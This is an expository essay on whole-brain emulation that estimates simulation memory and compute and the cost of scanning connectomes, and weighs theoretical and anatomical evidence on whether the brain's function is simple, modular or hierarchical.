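The LineShine simulation has the most synapses of any in the table, yet its wiring can be described surprisingly briefly. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small volumes and gave each a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They took the probability that a neuron in one volume connects to a neuron in another from diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres. Within each volume, they used a standard circuit of layered cell types. They drew the strength and delay of each synapse from a bell curve.

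Storing 100 trillion synapses takes a great deal of memory, so the researchers developed a way to regenerate them instead. When a neuron fires, the program can feed the neuron's identity and a fixed seed into a random-number generator, which produces the same connections for that neuron every time. In a test on part of the model, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of its previous level.

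The trick works because the simulated wiring contains little information. A table of connection probabilities for every pair of 20,000 volumes has 400 million entries, which fit in about 2 gigabytes. A full list of 100 trillion measured connections would take roughly 450 terabytes, more than 200,000 times as much. The difference is the information that a connectome would add, including any changes a person's experience has made to the wiring.

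The regeneration method also requires synapses that never change, because the program would have to store any synapse changed by learning. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because they consider the biological evidence too limited to set its rules across a whole brain. They demonstrate the simulation with spikes from 5,638 neurons in two versions, one set up as healthy and one as epileptic. They compared the two with each other, not with recordings from patients.

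### Memory and computing for a human brain

A simulator needs more memory than a list of connections would take, because it also stores each synapse's strength and delay, and indexes for finding synapses quickly. In the largest Jülich run, each processor held 2.5 billion synapses in 64 gigabytes, or at most 25 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses take 2.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The LineShine simulation needs at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory.

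LineShine has 13 petabytes of memory in total. A simulation of the human brain would fit comfortably if the brain has 100 trillion synapses, but at the upper estimate of 1,000 trillion it would need 25 petabytes and wouldn't fit.

The number of operations depends on how often the synapses are active. With 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses and average firing rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, a brain has between 5 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did a similar calculation with lower rates, of 0.1 to 1 spike a second. He assumed 1 to 100 operations per event and got a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%.

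Carlsmith's range is for a machine that does what a brain does with the best possible software. An emulation can take far more:

| What the program computes | Operations per second for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|
| Synaptic events only (Carlsmith's assumptions) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| One voltage per neuron, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁶ |
| A compact network copy of a rat neuron (8,000 parameters), every millisecond | about 10¹⁸ |
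| The first deep-network copy of the same neuron (10 million parameters), every millisecond | about 10²¹ |
| Hundreds of compartments per neuron, at Fugaku's cost per cell | about 2 × 10²¹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a spiking network, for ion channels, and for chemical concentrations | 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ |

The Fugaku row is scaled from the mouse simulation, for which Feng and colleagues give an estimated performance of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The simulation ran 32 times slower than real time, so each second of mouse cortex took about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 23 billion per neuron. Human neurons have more branches and synapses, so they would probably need more operations than this.

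These estimates differ by a factor of up to a trillion, mostly because it is uncertain how much detail matters. The two networks that copy the rat neuron reproduce it about equally well, but one takes about a thousand times less computing. If someone finds an equally compact description of human neurons, a human brain could run in real time on a machine roughly as powerful as today's largest. If dendrites need full compartmental models, it would take about a thousand such machines.

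That assumes the machines work at full speed, which they don't on this task. The part of LineShine that Feng and colleagues used has a theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and their simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶, about 1% of that. Spikes are small, scattered messages, averaging 357 bytes in the LineShine run, while the network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. The processors also spend much of their time fetching synapses from scattered places in memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the links between processors now limit mammalian simulations more than processing power does.

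At the speed of the Fudan model, an hour's conversation would take five days, which is tolerable for a test of intelligence. But a copy of an infant's brain would need more than 2,000 years to reach the age of 18, so the copy would have to start from a scan of an adult or run much faster.

### The cost of scanning

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map every connection in a mouse brain, according to Asimov Press. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost 200 to 300 million dollars. Correcting the tracing software's mistakes by hand would cost another 7 to 21 billion dollars, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

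Proofreading accounts for most of the cost, which comes to between 100 and 300 dollars for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons. That is much cheaper than in the past. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost 16,500 dollars per neuron and that recent work on larval zebrafish cost about 100. Mouse neurons are bigger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva.

The Asimov Press essay claims that three advances now make it feasible to map the whole mouse connectome in about five years for 100 million dollars. That is about 1.40 dollars per neuron, including imaging, and 70 to 210 times cheaper than the Wellcome estimate.

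- **Expansion microscopy.** Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells to 20 times its original width, so that light microscopes can see details that used to require an electron microscope.
- **Protein barcodes.** The nonprofit E11 Bio makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which show up as a distinct colour. Software can then match two pieces of the same fibre even if it lost track of the fibre between them.
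- **Automatic proofreading.** Google's PATHFINDER gets through about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour.

A mouse brain has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so proofreading it at PATHFINDER's rate would take 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of human work at 20 dollars each, proofreading alone would cost about 150 million dollars, more than the whole claimed budget. The claim therefore depends on barcodes removing much of the remaining work. It also assumes that methods tested on small samples will work together across an entire brain, and that nearly every neuron will carry a readable barcode. Twenty-seven proteins, each either present or absent, would give enough combinations to label 70 million neurons uniquely, although only neighbouring neurons need different codes.

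A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. If the cost grew in proportion to volume, mapping a human brain would cost about $240 billion with the new methods, or $17 trillion to $51 trillion based on the Wellcome estimate. The images would take up more than a zettabyte (a million petabytes), several hundred thousand times the memory needed to run the finished model.

Barcodes would also be hard to use in people. The neurons have to make the proteins themselves, so almost every cell in the brain would need new genes while the person was still alive. Without barcodes, human proofreading would have to become cheap in some other way. The price covers only the wiring. The experiments that supply the constants and learning rules cost extra, and nobody knows how much because nobody knows which constants a model needs.

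### What experts expect

In the 2007 Oxford workshop's poll, most participants favoured emulating the brain at a level between spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that emulators might have to include details of how proteins combine, at least at first, though a mature emulation could leave most of this out. The participants agreed on a scan resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres for the level most of them favoured.

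This was a show of hands at a workshop on emulation. The participants were well informed, but sceptics had little reason to attend.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a much larger survey of 312 neuroscientists, including specialists in how the brain stores memories. About 70% agreed that long-term memories are maintained mainly by the pattern and strength of connections, but respondents did not agree on which physical features of the tissue matter most. The median estimate was about 40% for the chance that someone could extract memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and about the same for creating an emulation from a preserved brain. The median predicted dates for emulation were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans.

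People who work on emulation tend to be more optimistic. In May 2026 an Allen Institute article reported estimates of three to eight years for the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly, and a few decades for humans. The Asimov Press essay calls it plausible that its readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer. These opinions are not independent. The Allen Institute article is about the report by Zanichelli and colleagues and quotes two of them, and the essayist says he wrote a long report on the subject before changing his mind.

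The field's forecast is for a complete fly or fish to be emulated by about 2034, roughly a decade before the survey's median date for the much smaller worm. Part of the gap may come from disagreement about what counts as an emulation. Someone who would accept a model that predicts most neurons' activity and a few behaviours will give an earlier date than someone who expects the simulated worm to sleep, search and learn. There is no agreed test that would make the two answers comparable.

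A survey like this can show how much neuroscientists disagree and on which questions. The 40% figures, for example, are evidence that the field regards emulation from a preserved brain as neither obviously possible nor absurd. But a median doesn't show the spread of opinion, since a group split between 10% and 70% can have the same median as one that agrees on 40%. The respondents have also never seen anyone extract a complex memory from a preserved brain, so they have had no chance to learn how accurate their estimates are.

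Past forecasts suggest that predictions about computers deserve more trust than predictions about biology. Diesmann told Deutschlandfunk in 2013 that the next generation of supercomputers, which perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, would have enough memory to represent every synapse in a human brain. Those machines now exist, and he was right if each synapse takes 25 bytes and the lower estimate of the synapse count is correct. The Human Brain Project's simulation, due in the same decade, also needed biological data, which didn't arrive.

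## Theoretical reasons for and against a simple function

A working emulation of a human brain would talk and learn like a person, and it would contain hundreds of terabytes of wiring data. Its builders could ask whether the function it computes has a much shorter description, or whether it divides into parts that they could study one at a time. The data needed to build an emulation is still missing, so theorists have argued from how brains evolve, how they learn, and what any computation must look like.

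### The case for a mess

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, state the messy view most plainly. They write that human-like performance seems "exceptionally hard to compress into a compact representation". Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go, and compressing complex systems of this kind tends to reduce their performance. Because people can also recognise a cat and hold a conversation, Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with human abilities to be even less compressible than one that only plays Go.

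One argument against a simple function is that the world it has to capture is complicated. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that there is a red one in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so a brain that knows them all has to store each one. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and may know megabytes about each. At one megabyte per category, that is 30 gigabytes, or about 30,000 long novels.

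That is far more than anyone could read and hold in mind, but 15,000 times smaller than the 450 terabytes needed to list the brain's connections. Lillicrap and Kording could therefore be right that the function has no compact description even if most of the wiring is irrelevant to behaviour.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct Fit to Nature*, reach a similar view by comparing brains with artificial networks. They argue that both learn by adjusting very many connections to fit very many examples, and that such models "do not learn simple, human-interpretable rules". A child who has watched thousands of thrown balls may predict where the next one will land by comparing it with similar throws, whereas a physicist can use a one-line formula. The child's method needs a large store of experience and goes wrong for throws unlike any the child has seen. If brains mostly work as the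 child does, the function they compute may take a long description even where the world follows simple rules.

According to *Direct Fit to Nature*, scientists mistake the results of this blind fitting for elegant design. By contrast, Robin Hanson writes in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that brain scientists see familiar design principles in brains, even though evolution designed those brains.

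Evolution is another reason to expect a messy structure, because it changes working animals a little at a time and can't start again from a clean design. *Robustness and complexity* (2023) describes a ratchet that could result. Suppose a brain acquires a circuit that corrects the errors of an older one. Small faults in the older circuit now do less harm, so natural selection removes fewer of them and the older circuit decays. The animal then depends on the correcting circuit, which can decay in the same way if another circuit evolves to correct it. The result would be a densely wired system with many ordered layers, but with a long description and few separable parts.

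Lee points out in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that engineers want systems they can reason about, whereas natural selection does not favour brains that are mathematically tractable.

These arguments make it likely that the function is hard to understand, which is a weaker claim than that it has no short description. *A twenty-first century statistical physics of life* (2024) notes that researchers can sometimes remove up to 99% of a trained network's parameters without much loss of performance, but relating the parameters to what the network does is extremely difficult. A network that nobody understands can therefore have a hundred times as many parameters as it needs. Mathematicians have also proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object, so failing to find a short one is weak evidence that none exists.

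Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may eventually find a compact way to describe trained networks. They don't claim that brains lack hierarchy, and they suggest that real brains might be strongly modular, which would make them easier to understand than artificial networks.

### Simon's watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic reason to expect complex systems to have nested modules. It describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who each make watches with 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then groups of ten groups, then the whole watch, which takes 111 small assemblies. An interruption undoes only the assembly Hora is working on.

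Suppose Tempus and Hora each have a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever they add a part. Tempus needs 1,000 steps in a row without an interruption, which takes about 2.3 million attempted steps on average. Hora needs ten in a row, 111 times over, which takes about 1,170 attempted steps. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times faster.

Simon argues that complex things evolve much sooner when there are stable intermediate forms. He makes a related point with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who has to find the whole combination at once faces 10²⁰ possibilities and needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time in about 500 tries. Similarly, when parts are separate, selection can favor an improvement to one part whatever state the others are in.

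*Chapter 8*, a set of University of Colorado course notes on Simon's essay, defines what he called a nearly decomposable system as one whose subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. A house with thick inner walls is an example. The air within each room reaches an even temperature in minutes, while heat takes hours to pass between rooms. Predicting tomorrow's temperature therefore requires one number per room and no knowledge of the air currents. If the brain were nearly decomposable, it would have scale separation above the level of the neuron, so its large-scale behaviour would have a shorter description than its wiring.

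Simon's argument applies only partly to brains. The stable intermediate forms in evolution are complete ancestors, not partly assembled brains that fall apart when work is interrupted. Each ancestor could have had a densely connected brain that worked. The argument therefore shows that modules would speed up evolution, but not that brains must have them.

The number of modules also doesn't determine the length of the description. If Hora's 111 assemblies were all different, her instructions would be about as long as Tempus's. Simon thought complex systems often have simple descriptions because they are redundant, meaning that they repeat the same kinds of part. A brain with nested modules could still lack that redundancy, particularly if each module had learned something different.

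Simon also noted that the sample of complex systems that people understand may be biased. If some complex systems are not hierarchical, they may largely escape human observation and understanding, because analysing them would take too much memory and calculation. The fact that well-understood systems tend to be hierarchical is therefore weaker evidence that the brain is hierarchical than it looks.

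### A recipe of less than a gigabyte

The size of the genome provides a more direct argument for simplicity. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) compares this with the information needed to name the target of every synapse. For 100 trillion synapses, that is the 450 terabytes mentioned above, or about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly too high for 100 trillion synapses and about right for 1,000 trillion.

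The true gap is larger, because much of the genome doesn't code for anything and most genes have roles outside the brain. Unlike a human's genes, those of the worm *C. elegans* could in principle list every connection between its neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a complete table of which of its 302 neurons connect would take about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million.

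Human genes must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Zador thinks animals inherit much more useful rules than that, because many animals function soon after birth. A colt can walk within hours, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own.

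Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works without training. They first trained an artificial network with 636,010 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits. They then gave each of its units a binary label and trained a much smaller network, which represented the genome, to predict the strength of the connection between any two units from their labels. They rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, trained it a little more, and repeated the cycle 500 times, so that the large network's connections gradually became ones the small network could generate.

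| Task | Compression | Result without further training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% for the uncompressed, fully trained network) |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% when fully trained) |
| A shooting video game | about 3,500-fold | nearly as good as after full training |
| Running with a simulated cheetah body | 4.9-fold | close to the fully trained level |

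An untrained network would get about 10% of the digits or photographs right. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy on the digits fell to that level, so their specific pattern mattered.

The experiment shows that a working network can have a far shorter description than its list of connections. The compression was well short of the 600,000-fold that a human brain would need, but these networks were tiny, and a set of rules of this kind can stay small as the network it describes grows. Some of the compression also came from the networks having more parameters than they needed. Shuvaev and colleagues note that ordinary pruning can remove 90% of a network's parameters with minimal loss.

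The compressed rules were sometimes specific to the task. Connections generated for digits gave no advantage when the network had to learn to recognise clothes, and slowed learning slightly. For the photographs, the first two layers transferred well to reading house numbers, but the last two made learning slower than starting from scratch. If brains are similar, the early stages of perception may follow general rules while later stages contain much special-purpose detail.

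### Growing a brain and describing an adult

Zador's other evidence for short rules is that the cortex looks similar throughout. The visual and auditory cortices are wired in much the same way, although each has its peculiarities. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the whole cortex consists of copies of one basic circuit.

Even if that's right, the adult brain could have a long description. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the basic circuit has 10,000 neurons with 1,000 connections each, all within the circuit. Writing down one copy takes about 17 megabytes. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, enough for 1.6 million copies. If learning and chance change a tenth of the connections in each copy, recording the changes takes about 3.6 terabytes, roughly 200,000 times as much as the basic circuit.

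Lillicrap and Kording draw the same distinction between the rules for learning and what those rules produce. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but after training the network has millions of weights that nobody knows how to summarise. They conjecture that in brains, too, the rules for development and learning may be much easier to understand than the connections that result. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* makes the same point about direct-fit models, describing them as "conceptually simple and parsimonious" despite their millions of adjustable numbers.

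The genome count and the messy view are largely compatible, because a short set of genetic rules for growth and learning can produce an adult brain with a long list of connections.

A complete recipe for the adult brain is arguably a description of it, in the way that a few lines of code describe the first million digits of π, but the recipe would have to include the person's experience as well as the genome. Zador compares a gigabyte to an hour or so of streaming video. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 105,000 hours of experience by the age of 18, which would fill about 105 terabytes at that rate. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the same problem for artificial networks. The architecture, training objective and learning algorithm together give a compact account of a network, but a full description seems to have to include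 the dataset, which isn't compact. The review leaves open whether some condensed set of essential properties could replace the data.

Chance adds further complexity. An axon that grows past two equally suitable cells may connect to either, and neither the genome nor the person's experience determines which. An emulation of a particular person has to record such outcomes wherever they affect behaviour. An emulation of a generic human could set them with random numbers and invent a plausible childhood, so its shortest description might be much shorter than that of an emulation of any particular person.

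Nobody could use such a description today, because biologists don't know the rules of growth and learning in enough detail and simulations run far too slowly to cover a childhood. As with perfect play at chess, a short description might exist without helping to explain why a person did something.

Physicists often find a useful description between the list of parts and the recipe. For example, temperature and pressure are enough to predict how a gas will behave, despite its enormous number of molecules. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains have such a description. Gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may still be affected by events going back to birth. The two researchers expect middle-level descriptions to work for simple functions, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, but not for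 things like recognising objects.

### Building functions from few-input steps

Another argument for simple structure comes from the theory of artificial networks. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) argues that the functions people care about are special because of physics. Objects mostly interact with what is near them, the same laws hold everywhere, and complicated things form from simpler ones in stages. A network with many layers can follow those stages, and can need far fewer units as a result. The paper proves that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers, which is 4.3 billion units for 32 numbers. A deep network can multiply the 32 numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 31 multiplications of four units each, or 124 units.

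Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) define this kind of structure precisely in *Position*. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions, each of which depends on at most a small fixed number of inputs, and the number of simpler functions grows no faster than a polynomial in d, such as d² or d³. A network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ adjustable parameters to approximate such a function within an error ε, while a deep network that copies the composition needs about d ε⁻². With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 10 billion parameters compared with 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

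They then prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this property. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives a version of the proof. A Turing machine works on a tape divided into squares. The content of each square after a step depends only on that square and its two neighbours before the step, plus the machine's internal state if it is working there, so a small function with few inputs can compute it. A calculation that takes 1,000 steps uses at most about 1,000 squares, so about a million such functions chained together can reproduce the whole calculation.

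*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) argues, as a counterexample, that the path of a mass under the gravity of many other masses doesn't come from a few functions of a few inputs each. This is right if "few" applies to the number of functions, but the definition allows many functions, as long as each has few inputs. A program can calculate the pull of each mass separately, add the pulls two at a time, move everything a little and repeat, and each of these steps has few inputs.

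Researchers also disagree about where compositional structure comes from. Lin and colleagues look for its source in physics, whereas *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), an earlier paper by Poggio and others, considers whether the wiring of the cortex imposes it on the problems people choose to solve. If it does, the success of deep networks on human problems might be evidence about the brain, but it would not show that the world has this structure independently of the brain.

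### Unrolling a simulated brain

The same construction works on a neuron-level simulation. In each time step, a neuron's next state depends on its own state and the signals arriving at its synapses. With 100 trillion synapses in the brain, the average neuron has about 1,160 inputs. A program can add these inputs in pairs, which takes about 11 rounds, and then use the total to update the neuron. If learning changes the connections, the program also stores each synapse's strength and updates it from a few quantities, such as the activity of the two cells the synapse joins and the local level of dopamine.

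Written out step by step, a neuron-level simulation of one second of brain activity consists of about 10¹⁸ additions and updates, at 0.1 milliseconds per step, and each has only a few inputs. So a neuron-level simulation of any brain is a composition of few-input functions, however the brain is wired.

Claude Shannon showed that almost all functions of 300 yes-or-no inputs need about 2³⁰⁰/300 two-input logical operations to compute, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The state of a brain has far more than 300 variables, so physical devices, including brains, can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions of that state.

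But every program that anyone could run belongs to that minority too, including very messy ones. If someone rewired the simulated brain at random while keeping the number of connections, as Minnick and colleagues did with the fly, the unrolled version would have the same number of steps and the same number of inputs to each step, but it would probably behave nothing like a person. So composition in this sense can't distinguish an orderly brain from a scrambled one.

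It also doesn't imply either of the other kinds of hierarchy. In a randomly wired network, nearly half the connections run between the two halves of any equal division, so there are no nested modules. Unrolling orders the steps only by time. If neurons A and B excite each other, A affects B, which affects A a moment later, and neither ranks above the other.

Unrolling the network also doesn't shorten its description, because composition limits the computation needed to evaluate the function, not the information needed to specify it. An hour of activity takes about 3.6 × 10²¹ steps, but they all follow from the same wiring list and update rules, so the description is no longer for an hour than for a second. For the randomly wired network, the wiring list can hardly be compressed.

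A different way of computing the same function might still be much simpler. Danhofer and colleagues note that a single function can have many compositionally sparse forms. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in order takes 999 additions, but the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same answer in three operations. The unrolled simulation is like the long addition. It puts an upper limit on the function's complexity, but we don't know whether a shortcut like the formula exists.

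Finding a simple function from behaviour alone could be impossible in practice. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali which implies, on a standard assumption in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples of their inputs and outputs. Learning becomes feasible with training data for each of the simple functions that make up the larger one. For a brain, that would mean recording what individual neurons receive and send. This favours building an emulation cell by cell over fitting a model to what a person says and does.

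### Hanson's argument about brains and brain cells

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson compares the two main routes to human-level AI. Ordinary AI software needs algorithms that can substitute for a whole brain. An emulation instead needs a model that can substitute for what each brain cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its state and send signals out. Emulation also requires a scanner and a big enough computer, but both are easier to supply if cells are simpler. So the relative difficulty of the two routes mostly depends on whether brains or cells are harder to model.

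Many people expect ordinary AI to arrive before whole-brain emulation. Hanson takes this to imply that intelligence is essentially simple while brain cells are essentially complex, a combination he finds implausible. Evolution would have built something simple out of parts that can't be simplified, and every simpler variant it tried over a very long search would have destroyed the intelligence. He bets instead that intelligence is essentially complex and brain cells are essentially simple. In the early stages of sight and hearing, which engineers have partly emulated, what the cells do for the brain seems fairly simple. Humans also do a very wide range of tasks, which together may need a complex system even if each task needs only a simple one.

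Hanson's bet fits well with the messy view, since a complicated function is no obstacle to builders who have to understand only the cells.

His argument doesn't account for learning. He assumes that both routes require understanding something well enough to replace it, but people who train large networks understand the training procedure, not what the finished network does. Ordinary AI could therefore beat emulation even if intelligence is very complicated, as long as a short training procedure and enough data can produce it. Success with ordinary AI also wouldn't show that intelligence is simple, since the successful networks have an enormous number of weights.

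The coincidence may also be less strange than Hanson suggests. Evolution could reach more efficient brains only through small changes to brains that already worked, and all of those used neurons, so brains may have kept complicated cells for historical reasons. A commenter under the post raised a different objection, based on experience in a laboratory that simulated neural networks: a network built on a simple learning rule was much easier to model than the varied chemistry of real neurons. The cell is harder to model as a biological object, but Hanson's claim is only about what the cell does for the brain.

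*A Human Brain Of Ones and Zeros?* (The Dish, 2011) reported an earlier exchange between Hanson and Timothy Lee about whether cells can be simplified at all. Hanson argued that brains evolved to process signals, and that a signal processor works only if its signals are largely independent of everything else going on inside it. The weather has no such function, so it lacks this independence. In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, he cites as evidence that people on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters can still do most of what most jobs require.

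Lee replied that brains are like other natural systems that computers simulate badly. His example was protein folding. Biologists know the components and the chemistry, but he thought even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within his readers' lifetimes. Commenters objected that the theorem behind this claim concerns the hardest possible cases, which cells may never face. Deep networks have since become very good at predicting protein structures, and Danhofer and colleagues list this among the field's breakthroughs. The networks predict the final shape without reproducing the process by which the molecule folds.

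Hanson's point about signals supports scale separation at the level of the cell, where an emulation needs it. It doesn't support a simple or modular function, because cells that process signals very reliably can still form a tangled network whose larger parts depend on one another.

The evidence on single neurons supports his bet that a cell is easier to model than a brain. Spieler and colleagues matched a detailed model of a rat neuron using about 2,400 numbers, not counting the input weights. The total for a human brain depends on how much cells of the same type differ. If there were 5,000 types and all the cells of a type were identical, 12 million numbers would describe every cell. If each of the 86 billion neurons needed its own set, the total would be about 200 trillion, twice the lower estimate of the number of synapses. The cells would then add as much to the length of the description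 as the wiring does, even though each one was fairly simple.

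## What anatomy and recordings show about hierarchy in the brain

Neuroscientists test whether the brain has the modules that evolution may favour by tracing connections, studying damaged brains and recording from working ones. They have spent the longest studying ordered levels, mainly in the part of the monkey's cortex that handles vision. Anatomists divide this part into about thirty areas, which differ in their cells, their connections or their map of the visual scene. Most signals from the eye pass through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and then enter the cortex through one of these areas, the primary visual cortex (V1).

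### Ranking the monkey's visual areas

The cortex has six layers. Fibres from V1 to other visual areas start mostly in the upper layers and end in layer 4, while fibres returning to V1 start mostly in the deep layers and avoid layer 4. *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex* (Felleman and Van Essen, 1991) used this difference to rank areas throughout the visual system. It placed area B above area A if the fibres from A to B followed the outgoing pattern.

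Felleman and Van Essen collected 305 published connections among 32 areas, about 31% of those possible, and arranged the areas in levels so that nearly every connection ran in the expected direction. The hierarchy had ten levels, or 14 with the retina and thalamus at the bottom and the hippocampus and neighbouring entorhinal cortex at the top. About 10% of the pathways didn't fit cleanly. They couldn't tell whether these were real exceptions or mistakes in the data.

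The method ranks visual areas by the connections between them, so the relative order of two unconnected areas may remain unknown. About two thirds of the pairs of visual areas had no reported connection. In 1996 Claus Hilgetag and colleagues used a computer to search for the orderings that broke the fewest of the ranking rules implied by the connections. They found at least 150,000 equally good orderings, each breaking six rules, and only the available computing power limited the count.

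This result is only partial evidence against hierarchy, although opponents of hierarchy often cite it. Thirty-two areas can be ranked in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, even without ties. Even if there were a billion times as many equally good orderings as the search found, the anatomy would still exclude all but a minute fraction of the possible rankings. Six broken rules is also very few for more than 300 connections. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each connection, a typical ordering would break about half the rules. The monkey's visual cortex therefore has a strong overall order, but the data don't settle the exact rank of many areas in the middle.

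A more serious problem is that many people misread the famous diagram as a flowchart, with each level one step further from the eye, as Hilgetag and Goulas (2020) point out in *'Hierarchy' in the organization of brain networks*. The levels are based on the layers where fibres start and end, and many fibres skip levels. Areas on different levels often respond to a flash at nearly the same time. When the researchers instead ranked areas by the smallest number of connections between them and the retina, there were fewer levels, and areas that respond together shared a level, with one exception in the frontal lobe. A simulation with populations of integrate-and-fire neurons reproduced the response times almost perfectly from the connections between areas, without treating upward and downward connections differently.

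Hilgetag and Goulas also tested how close the visual system is to a simple chain. They placed the areas along a line and rearranged them to make the total distance spanned by the connections as small as possible. The smallest total for the real network was lower than for a random network of the same size, but higher than for a strict chain. Felleman himself later concluded, with Jay Hegdé, that visual processing isn't hierarchical and that the idea of a hierarchy is too simple.

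Hilgetag and Goulas think the regular pattern in which layers connect is a by-product of gradual changes across the cortex. V1 has densely packed neurons and sharply separated layers, while areas at the other extreme have sparser neurons and blurred layers. A connection from a denser area to a sparser one tends to start in the upper layers, and a connection in the other direction tends to start in the deep layers. If they are right, the ordering of areas is real but continuous, and researchers imposed the division into ten levels. This feature of the wiring would also be easy to describe, because a single number for each area would largely predict which layers its connections use.

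### Counting cells instead of sorting connections

Later work replaced the labels "up" and "down" with measurements. Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy of hierarchy*, injected brain areas in 26 monkeys with dyes that travel backwards along axons to the cells that send each area signals. For each pathway, they calculated the percentage of those cells that were in the upper layers. A purely upward pathway scores 100% and a purely downward one scores 0%.

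The results are graded. The motion area MT, for example, is clearly above V1 and V2 but only slightly above V4, an area concerned with shape and colour. The score for MT's input is 89% from V1 and 94% from V2, the next area along, but only 62% from V4. Two neighbouring areas in the frontal lobe, about six millimetres apart, score 50% in one direction and 58% in the other, so neither ranks clearly above the other.

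These scores narrow down the possible orderings because they measure how far apart two areas are as well as which is higher. Markov and colleagues also found that downward pathways outnumber upward ones and cross more levels, although upward pathways are stronger. An area near the top can therefore influence one near the bottom directly. This fits older recordings in which early visual areas showed activity that researchers had thought typical of higher areas.

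Hierarchical levels are less distinct in the mouse. D'Souza, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical and nonhierarchical features of the mouse visual cortical network*, injected V1 and nine other visual areas with a tracer that travels forwards along axons, using 23 mice. For the 80 of 90 possible pathways that were dense enough to analyse, they measured the fraction of labelling in layers 1 to 4 that was in layers 2 to 4. This fraction was 0.61 to 0.88 for pathways leaving V1 and 0.14 to 0.48 for pathways returning to it. Connections between the other areas mostly fell in between.

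The team then fitted a model that gave each area a height, so that the difference between two areas' heights predicted the ratio for the connection between them. The predicted ratios matched the measured ones well, with a correlation of 0.85. Five overlapping levels fitted best, with V1 alone at the bottom and an area called POR alone at the top. Many areas in between didn't differ reliably in height. Of 160 projection patterns the researchers classified, 44 went up, 50 down and 66 (about 41%) sideways.

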